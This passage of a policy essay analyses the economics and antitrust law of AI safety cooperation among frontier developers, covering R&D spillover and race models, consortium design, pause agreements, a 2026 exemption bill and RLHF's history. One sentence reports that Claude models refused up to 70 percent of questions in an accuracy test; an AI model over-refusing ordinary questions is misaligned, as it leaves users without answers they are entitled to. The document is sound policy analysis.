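a − A is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the firms' starting cost per unit, b is how steeply the price falls as the firms sell more, and g is how quickly research becomes expensive. The table uses a − A = 10, b = 1 and g = 4. The profits come from putting each research effort into d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's profit equation.

| Spillover | Effort if separate | Effort if joint | Profit if separate | Profit if joint |
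|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 11.77 | 12.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 12.70 | 12.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 13.20 | 13.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 13.28 | 14.29 |

Cooperation cuts research by more than a third when little leaks, and increases it by more than half when most of it leaks. The change comes at a spillover of one half, and the reason is in the equation for how much each firm sells:

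[(a − A) + (2 − s) × own research + (2s − 1) × rival's research] / 3b

If s is below one half, the last term is negative, so a firm's research takes sales from its rival. Two firms that care about their combined profit will agree to do less of it. If s is above one half, the research increases the rival's sales. A firm acting alone ignores that benefit and does too little research, so the two firms will agree to do more.

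The profit columns show that at a spillover of 0.2, firms earn more by cooperating, and they do it by cutting research. Companies that are keen to enter a joint safety venture therefore won't necessarily do more safety work, and they might welcome an excuse to do less.

In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out that the agreement itself can change the spillover. Members of a research group learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them, and if the members work in one laboratory, the spillover may approach 1. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also expected more leakage from general research than from work on a particular product, and more between firms with similar products.

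The terms of the agreement strongly affect how much research the firms do. Suppose two firms start with a spillover of 0.2 and agree to tell each other everything. Each one's effort rises from 1.14 to 1.43 if they also set their research budgets jointly, but falls to 0.63 if each goes on choosing its own budget, because each can wait for the other to do the work. The firms lose less than this drop suggests, since each now gets the full benefit of the other's research too. Still, a venture that only requires members to share what they find could end up with little to share. The agreement should also fix what each member contributes, as drug consortia do with fees, studies and scientists' time.

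Some of this carries over to AI safety. A good test for deception is general research, and because the leading models are built in similar ways, a method that works on one will often work on another. This suggests that evaluations have a high spillover once a developer describes them properly, so developers working separately probably do too little of this work. The spillover is likely to be lower for a safety method that depends on one company's private training process, at least until an employee who knows the process moves to another company.

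The exact threshold of one half doesn't carry over to AI safety research, because it depends on straight-line demand and on two identical firms that compete over quantities. In the model, research reduces the firms' costs, while safety research mostly reduces harm, much of which would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. The model also leaves out the case where one developer's safety team is far ahead. Under equal sharing, that developer would give away much more than it receives, so it may need something else in return, such as a lower fee or a larger say in what the group studies. The authors said that their model ignores "many crucial aspects" of research, and it includes no accidents, no secrets and no prize for finishing first.

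### When the rivals are racing

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on the prize for finishing first. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level, from no precautions to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

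The model also includes a number called enmity, which is how much a team minds losing and is assumed to be the same for every team. A team with an enmity of zero doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table below gives the risk of disaster for one case, calculated from the strategies in the paper. Enmity is 1, and each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 2, on a scale where dropping every precaution is worth 1. The percentages are meant to show only the direction of each effect, not the actual danger from AI.

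| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful. Knowing how capable rivals are also makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it will cut precautions to stay ahead, while a leader that knows only that it is very capable has less need to do so.

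Neither result always holds. When each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can reduce the risk because the winner is more likely to be a capable team that took few chances. When teams mind losing less, the risk is always lower, and knowing every team's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

The highest score always wins in that model, so luck plays no part once the race has started. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a weaker competitor win by luck and got a different result about knowledge. They found that it's safer for rivals to know each other's abilities unless a small lead nearly settles the race. In one of their examples, the threshold is fairly moderate. Secrecy becomes safer there once a lead worth a tenth of what a competitor would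 gain by dropping every precaution gives it more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how secrecy can harm competing countries. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

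Which result applies to AI companies depends on how much a small lead is worth. Companies in second place have done well commercially, and the company with the best model has changed often enough that one a few months behind doesn't have to panic. If small leads matter this little, developers would be safer knowing where their rivals stand. But a developer might believe that the first company to automate AI research will pull far ahead of the others. It would then think a small lead could decide who wins, and news of a close rival would give it a reason to hurry.

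Shared evaluations could spread this kind of news about rivals' progress. A developer that runs a common hacking test on an unreleased model and reports the score shows its rivals how far it has got, whereas a drug company that contributes rat studies reveals little about when its next drug will reach the market. A joint venture can avoid most of the problem by sharing only test methods and the scores of models already on sale. If it needs results from unreleased models, a neutral intermediary could hold them and tell members whether the test worked, without saying how well each model did.

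Even a successful safety method can have an unwelcome effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a country can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The first to succeed wins, and a disaster hurts both.

In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a country tries it, both countries always use it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the country that is behind can hold back because trying is too dangerous, and the total risk drops. A safety improvement that cut the danger of each attempt from 18 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the country that is behind would no longer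 hold back. Economists call this risk compensation. Similarly, a developer that got a better monitoring program from its rivals might use it to justify giving an AI agent control of systems that the developer would previously have kept off limits.

This doesn't mean that safety research generally backfires. Below 17 percent in the same example, both countries already use the most powerful version, so any further improvement makes them safer. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because the competitors would take the risk anyway. The result depends on both sides preferring to lose rather than have a disaster, and on both settling on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available. Stafford and colleagues found that it still holds with more than two competitors, and also when a disaster hurts only the country that causes it.

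Frontier developers already release their most powerful models soon after building them, so for most of them better safety probably just reduces risk. The exceptions would be uses that they now avoid because of the danger. For those, members could agree in advance how safe a system has to be before anyone uses it that way, so that a modest safety improvement doesn't lead them to take a much larger risk. But an agreement among leading companies not to offer something raises legal problems that exchanging test methods mostly doesn't.

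### Why a small group may find it easier

The race models suggest that having few competitors has some advantages, and so does an older argument by the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that small groups find it easier to provide things that benefit all their members. Suppose a new safety test costs $30 million to develop and would save an industry $100 million in total. If the industry has three equal companies, each saves about $33 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole test itself. With fifteen companies, each saves less than $7 million, so none will pay unless the others do.

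Olson thought that small groups provide too little of the goods they share. The largest member tends to contribute more than its share while the others wait. Similarly, two firms that share everything but set separate budgets do too little research. Olson also noticed that companies want few competitors when dividing up a market but many allies when asking for a tariff. AI developers may treat safety in both ways, since they have reason to keep a valuable training method among as few companies as possible, but a test that might prevent a public catastrophe is more useful if everyone runs it.

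A small group also makes it easier to notice who isn't contributing. Three members have three relationships to keep up, while the eighteen companies in the PSTC in 2015 had 153. Three safety teams can know each other personally, and they will notice if one of them sends nothing for six months. A member that expects to need the others' help next year has a reason to keep its promises.

A serious accident at one of the companies may also hurt the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident anywhere might close the whole industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and passes on lessons from their mistakes. Drug companies have also been hurt by a rival's problems, though less severely. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks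 and strokes. Within a year Pfizer had to withdraw a similar drug, partly for the same reason, and the FDA demanded stronger warnings on the painkillers that stayed on the market.

The nuclear case is encouraging, but most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies, unlike AI developers. An operator in Ohio could help one in Florida without losing customers to it, so companies had little commercial reason not to act on their fear of a common disaster. For AI developers, that fear has to outweigh the loss of secrets and sales. They also have to believe that an accident at one company would hurt them all. A company has less reason to help if it expects an accident to damage only the competitor that causes it, or expects new regulation to hurt smaller rivals more than itself.

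The argument that a few close rivals gain from sharing is probably strongest for incident reports. These reports help prevent accidents that would hurt every member, and they needn't reveal how a model was trained. But in a small group, members would soon work out which company an anonymous report came from. A rule against using the reports in advertising or sales would more directly address the fear that rivals will exploit them, and a member that broke the rule would be easy to identify.

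### Do companies hold back what they find?

Drug companies have withheld safety findings, even from a regulator. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to give the FDA certain safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. The PSTC's staff had a milder complaint, that members withheld data from the new biomarkers for commercial and legal reasons. So companies can take part in a successful consortium and still not share a good deal of what they know.

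The most direct evidence about a frontier developer comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. Current and former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had tightened its publication rules to protect its competitive position. One employee said it had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and another paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT in case it looked like an attack. A person close to DeepMind said the company doesn't block papers about security weaknesses and regularly publishes them. Only one employee described the blocked papers, and that account was partly denied, so the report can't show how common the practice is.

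In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, made a wider complaint in an open letter. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about their systems' risks and safeguards, and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They didn't cite specific findings that a company had suppressed, perhaps partly because of confidentiality agreements.

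OpenAI and Anthropic showed in August 2025 that direct rivals can test each other's models and publish what they find, including unflattering results. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of accuracy. Both companies turned off some of their usual safeguards so that the other could test the models properly. The models were already on sale, so the companies had less to lose from the exchange, and each knew that the other would publish too.

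The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead found very few public details of how this works, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies share information or how detailed it is.

Research on withholding can't include the findings that companies successfully hide. The cases above suggest that commercial caution affects what companies publish but doesn't stop all sharing. A joint venture could reduce the temptation to withhold results by asking members to register each test before running it. The intermediary would then notice if a result never arrived. Drug regulators require companies to register many clinical trials for the same reason.

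### What happens when an important company stays out

The PSTC can work without most of the drug industry. Of the ten largest companies in Hall's ranking, only Johnson & Johnson, Merck and Roche are on its current membership list, and together they have about 14 percent of the world market. A company that doesn't join can still use a kidney test once the FDA has qualified the test. The consortium misses out on some money and data from that company, but its members don't lose customers to the company by joining.

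In AI, one absent company can change whether the others gain from cooperating. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed on demanding tests that delayed each release by a month. Meta or SpaceXAI could use that month to catch up. Felstead's list of Frontier Model Forum members included Meta but not SpaceXAI, and reports of the planned Standards Authority suggest that its first assessments would probably leave Meta out. The three companies would have to decide whether to accept the delay, and each would worry that the others were about to abandon the agreement.

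In modelling races, Stafford and colleagues found that a hostile competitor somewhat behind the leaders may take greater risks than one that has caught up, provided that it minds losing enough and has a real chance of winning by cutting corners. A competitor hopelessly far behind tends not to take those risks. The leading Chinese developers could be the riskier kind of competitor, since they are only months behind and their government treats AI as a contest with the United States. An American safety group that shut them out and presented itself as a way of staying ahead might encourage them to take greater risks.

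*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a possible bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the competitor that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. They have states in mind, and companies would find such a promise harder to check. But a similar bargain could work on a smaller scale. A safety group could give an outside developer access to its testing tools and incident reports if the developer ran the tests and reported its own incidents.

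Wherever a developer is based, once it lets anyone download its model, it can't withdraw the copies or monitor their use, and users can often train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A safeguard that works well for members' online services may therefore do little for these models. Tests before release are more useful because they take place while the developer can still withhold the model.

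These cases suggest that membership rules should differ by kind of work. The group could offer its ordinary test methods to everyone, including companies that pay nothing, because members are safer when outsiders use the methods and lose few sales by sharing them. It could share incident reports only with companies that contribute their own. Any agreement to delay releases would have to include the competitors most able to take the members' customers, or the delay would have to be short enough that members would keep to it without those competitors.

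## Staying within competition law when the members are the leading firms

The commercial reason for including every strong competitor in an agreement also makes the agreement legally risky. If three AI developers delay their releases together, customers who dislike the delay can buy from a fourth, but if every developer delays, customers have no alternative, which American competition (antitrust) law aims to prevent. Drug safety consortia seldom have this problem, because they don't include every important company and don't decide when anyone's drug goes on sale.

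### What the law asks of rivals that work together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal per se, without considering whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, comparing competition under the agreement with what would probably have happened without it.

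In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce these laws, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In one example, two of only three carburettor makers agree that one will design for even-numbered model years and the other for odd-numbered ones. Both would save on design costs, but the agencies considered this illegal per se because the firms hadn't combined any work and had only agreed not to compete. Two AI developers that took turns releasing models to allow more time for safety tests could face the same objection.

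The agencies are more lenient with firms that actually combine money, staff or technology. They judge a restriction under the rule of reason if the firms' joint work reasonably needs it. They also ask whether the firms could have achieved much the same benefit by a practical means that restricted competition less.

Congress gave joint research extra protection in 1984 with what is now the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*. Courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures that qualify, and the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. The U.S. Congress (1993) extended it to joint production and kept the incentive for companies to disclose their ventures. Those that notify both federal antitrust agencies pay only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they later lose a private antitrust case.

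The Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products, exchanges of price and sales information that the research doesn't need, or most limits on members' other research. AI developers could therefore build a common test of hacking ability under the Act, but it wouldn't protect a promise among themselves not to release any model that fails the test. Each company could still decide by itself to hold such a model back.

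### How concentration changes the answer

The 2000 guidelines described two "safety zones", in which the agencies would challenge a venture only in extraordinary circumstances. The general zone covered ventures whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each market the venture might affect. The research zone had no limit on market share, but it required at least three independent research efforts outside the venture with the skills, equipment and incentive to do closely similar work. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

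The table applies both tests to two versions of the PSTC and two possible AI groups. The drug shares are based on world sales, and the AI share is Menlo Ventures' estimate for business use.

| Members | Combined share of 20 percent or less? | Three similar research efforts outside? |
|---|---|---|
| The PSTC today | Yes, at about 14 percent for its three largest members | Yes |
| The PSTC's eighteen companies in 2015 | Probably not | Yes |
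| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | No, at about 88 percent | Probably, if Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers count |
| Every leading frontier developer | No | Only for work that outsiders can do |

The drug companies' share of world sales may understate their market power. The agencies would look at each affected market, and the members might together sell most of the treatments for one disease. The PSTC has a stronger case for qualifying for the research zone, because many other companies can study kidney damage in rats, and any of them could continue if the consortium stopped.

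For AI, the result depends on the kind of research. Universities, government institutes and non-profit groups can test models that are already on sale, so plenty of independent research would continue outside a venture that studied released models. Few of them can examine an unreleased model or how a company trained it. A venture that included every leading developer could therefore account for nearly all research of that kind, and if its members chose to go slowly, no one else could overtake them.

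A venture outside both zones wasn't automatically illegal. The agencies noted that many such ventures were harmless or good for competition, but the members would have to justify the venture in more detail. Developers could reasonably argue that a common evaluation needs all of them, because a test has to work on models that different companies trained in different ways. They would find it harder to explain why a single joint programme should develop every new safety method, since two or three competing teams might find better ones.

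The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. This didn't make any venture illegal, because the guidelines had never bound the courts, but it left companies without an official threshold to aim for. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should cover, and listed information sharing as a possible topic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses without guidance.

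### What the PSTC's lawyers had to settle

The lawyers drafting the PSTC's legal agreement had to settle who would own any inventions, what the companies had to keep confidential and when they would publish. They also had to keep the exchange of information within antitrust law. Once all the companies had accepted the same terms, a scientist at one company could describe a urine test to a rival company without a new negotiation.

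Some of these terms also make the consortium easier to defend against an antitrust complaint. A written scope limited to kidney markers gives members no reason to discuss prices or launch dates. The limits on patents and the FDA's practice of qualifying a test for every company stop members from turning a shared test into a private advantage.

The consortium also doesn't have to restrict anyone's sales, because the FDA decides whether a drug is too harmful to approve, and the maker's rivals have no part in the decision. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so developers may be tempted to agree among themselves on what to hold back, which would carry the greatest legal risk for them under the Sherman Act.

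### When carmakers used joint research to do less

Antitrust officials have good reason to look closely at joint safety work by dominant firms. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had worked together on the controls since the 1950s and shared their patents without charge, an arrangement that appeared to serve the public.

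According to the government, the carmakers had agreed that none of them would try to beat the others, and that they would announce and install new equipment only on dates they had all accepted. The complaint alleged that in 1961 they delayed a device to reduce engine fumes until the 1963 models for cars sold outside California, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved controls from independent suppliers and required them on 1966 cars, the carmakers found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

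The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. They promised to stop coordinating installation dates and to license the shared patents free to anyone who asked. In California, the independent suppliers gave the state evidence that the carmakers' timetable was too slow, which also shows why the later guidelines counted research efforts outside a venture.

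The European Commission found a similar arrangement among German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger tank lets a car use more fluid and so remove more pollution, but takes up space and costs money. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies reached an understanding on tank sizes and on how much fluid their cars would use. Each then knew that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

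In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies that some parts of their cooperation were acceptable: agreeing on a standard opening for filling the tank, discussing the quality of the fluid and jointly developing software to control the dose.

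The carmakers' lawful work helped each of them build a better system, but they also reached an unlawful understanding about how good those systems needed to be. Members of an AI venture could similarly develop a monitoring program together and publish how well it works. If they also agreed that nobody would install it before a certain date, or that nobody would advertise a stricter one, they would be repeating what the carmakers did. The venture's rules should state that any member may adopt a safeguard earlier or go further than the common standard.

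### Research, information and agreed slowdowns

Joint research on evaluations carries the least legal risk. It resembles what the PSTC does, and the 1984 Act was written for such projects. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thought a well-drafted AI safety venture could qualify. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, possibly because work on unreleased ones would attract more attention from regulators. A neutral intermediary could reduce this risk by running the tests itself and keeping each member's release plans from the others.

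The legal risk of sharing information depends on what the companies share and what they do next. If one developer warns others that a certain trick bypasses models' safety training, each can fix its own model and compete as before. The warning is much harder to defend if the developer includes the launch date and price of its next model.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, is a difficult case. Some developers use it to copy a competitor's model without permission. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional committee in June 2026 that such copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. The evidence needed to catch it is scattered across many companies, and Meserole asked for clear guidance on what they may share (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

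Meserole was more specific when a congressman questioned him. He said that the Forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

The lawyers' caution makes some sense. Developers that exchange the network addresses of fraudulent accounts act much like banks that warn each other about fraud. But an effective response might require all of them to refuse service to the same customer, and such an agreement among competitors can be an illegal boycott. Distillation also threatens the companies' sales, so a court might wonder whether they were protecting the public or their own lead. The companies could lower the risk by sharing the evidence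 and deciding separately whom to block.

Agreements to slow development carry by far the most legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

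If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. A formal promise to pause together looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn per se. Under an intermediate arrangement, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would decide when they must pause. Felstead considered this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make the pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

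The public benefit of a pause might not make it lawful, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who aren't their customers, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

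A law could remove the antitrust problem by requiring every developer to stop when a model fails a certain test, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. A joint venture could then develop the test and leave the government to set the consequences, as the PSTC does with the FDA.

### The dispute over an exemption in 2026

Some members of Congress want to protect cooperation more directly. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with two representatives as House sponsors. Schiff's office promoted it mainly as a defence against distillation and other threats to national security, but the bill's list of risks also includes help with biological and other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself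 dangerously.

Companies could exchange information or assistance on those risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the proposed restriction. They wouldn't need the department's approval, and the public couldn't obtain the notice under freedom of information law.

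Under the bill, a company accused of an antitrust violation would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. It would also need internal controls on how its staff used information from rivals. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The risks listed in the bill are mostly catastrophic, so a shared test of whether chatbots worsen users' depression would probably get no new protection. The bill explicitly refuses to permit price-fixing, market division and boycotts under its clause on sharing information, but its clause on agreed delays has no such list. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should prevent most abuses of that clause, and Congress could close the gap by applying the list to both clauses.

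The argument became much more public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

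Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They claim that the public exchange about slowing down if others did the same was part of an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the executives reached an agreement, and public support for an idea may not be enough to prove that.

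Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC Chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

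The question still seems to be open in early December 2026, with no sign of a ruling on the subscribers' claims, new guidance from the agencies or a vote in Congress on the Schiff and Banks bill. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Is the law really what stops them?

Supporters of an exemption argue that fear of the law prevents useful cooperation even where the law would probably allow it. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers. Checking each contact takes time, and a busy researcher may give up. Schnabel and Crane aren't neutral, since they had developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, but they had also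 thought carefully about why milder remedies might fail. New guidelines would tell companies what the federal agencies intend to do but wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

Schnabel and Crane's best precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies found that some companies weren't sharing information about threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that such sharing was generally acceptable, but enough doubt remained for Congress to pass an exemption the following year. Schnabel and Crane concede that the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but they value the certainty it gave. They offer no figures on how much sharing increased afterwards.

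Opponents think the leading companies would use an exemption to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse. ProMarket warned that a coalition formed to defend against dangerous AI could become a front for a cartel. Companies have used safety rules this way before. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential fire safety code and vote to keep plastic pipe out of it. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court later allowed a plastic pipe maker's antitrust claim to stand.

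Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, asked them how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The most common answer was that existing law could handle such agreements but that guidance would help. One respondent preferred direct regulation of AI, and another suggested a standards body. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers don't show what antitrust lawyers in general believe. Still, those who opposed an exemption had different political views.

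The two sides are partly discussing different activities. Competition law is a real obstacle to an agreed pause, and the Chamber's experts would mostly leave that obstacle in place. The companies' behaviour suggests that the obstacle to joint research is much smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed an agreement to share information about threats, and the leading companies are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also says that existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests.

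Companies may also blame the law because that is easier than admitting to a safety researcher that they don't want to help a competitor. Schnabel and Crane themselves accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play some part. An antitrust exemption would test whether the law is the real obstacle, since companies could no longer cite it as a reason for refusing to share.

Schnabel and Crane argue that the 1984 Act rarely helps because researchers need to contact each other quickly and informally, without writing a contract first. A standing consortium can avoid some of this difficulty. The PSTC negotiated one contract at the start, and scientists then worked under it for years. An AI group could do the same and notify the agencies to limit the damages it might have to pay. It would still need a quick way to get legal advice when a new kind of problem came up.

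The group could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. These letters can take months, which is too slow for an emergency but acceptable for a body meant to last ten years. The government can issue them faster when it wants to. Early in the Covid pandemic, the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed. In July 2020 the department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and four other companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. The companies had agreed not to discuss prices, and the arrangement would end with the emergency.

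## Choosing safety research that does not mainly improve rivals' products

Competition law leaves AI developers fairly free to do safety research together, but they may still hesitate over research that would make a competitor's model sell better. The PSTC's members have less to worry about, because a kidney test doesn't make a rival's drug work better. In AI, a method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too, because customers also want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. Here, "dual-use technique" means a safety method that also makes a model more capable or easier to sell.

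Drug companies can profit from safety tests too, since a good test sometimes keeps a promising drug from being abandoned. Suppose a new treatment for muscular dystrophy seems to be harming patients' livers, and the company is about to stop the trial. A normal result for GLDH, a liver marker that muscle injury barely affects, would give the company a reason to continue. Sarepta, a PSTC member, develops treatments for muscular dystrophy and presumably sees the commercial value of such a test. But the test can only help a drug that already works, while an AI training method becomes part of the product.

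### How a safety method became part of the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to specify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a formula that rewards the system for doing well. This is easy for a video game with a score and much harder for a robot that should scramble an egg. With a bad formula, the robot may earn a high reward for doing something nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), written by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem with wider concerns that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals.

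Their method lets people teach a goal that they can recognise but can't define. A person watches two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of a clip. If the scores for the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

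e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Two clips with equal total scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by 1 has about a 73 percent chance. The system then practises to get the highest predicted score it can, while people keep comparing new clips. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text from the internet, which often did not do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to score answers. Finally, OpenAI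 trained GPT-3 on about 31,000 requests from its customers to give answers that the reward model scored higher.

The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred the one with the extra training about 85 percent of the time. That training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

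The safety results were more mixed. When the trained model had to rely on a text it was given, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and when asked to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3, presumably because it was better at following instructions.

OpenAI used much the same training for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Some safety researchers later argued that work on RLHF had done more harm than good by speeding up commercial AI, but Christiano disagreed. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought it plausible that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment. Another comment attributed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly to much weaker underlying models, which would mean RLHF deserves less of the credit or blame. Christiano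 described RLHF in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*.

Developers still use RLHF, though they now combine it with other training, such as rewards for solving maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The company uses the document both when Claude learns from examples and when it learns from rewards, as Askell discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

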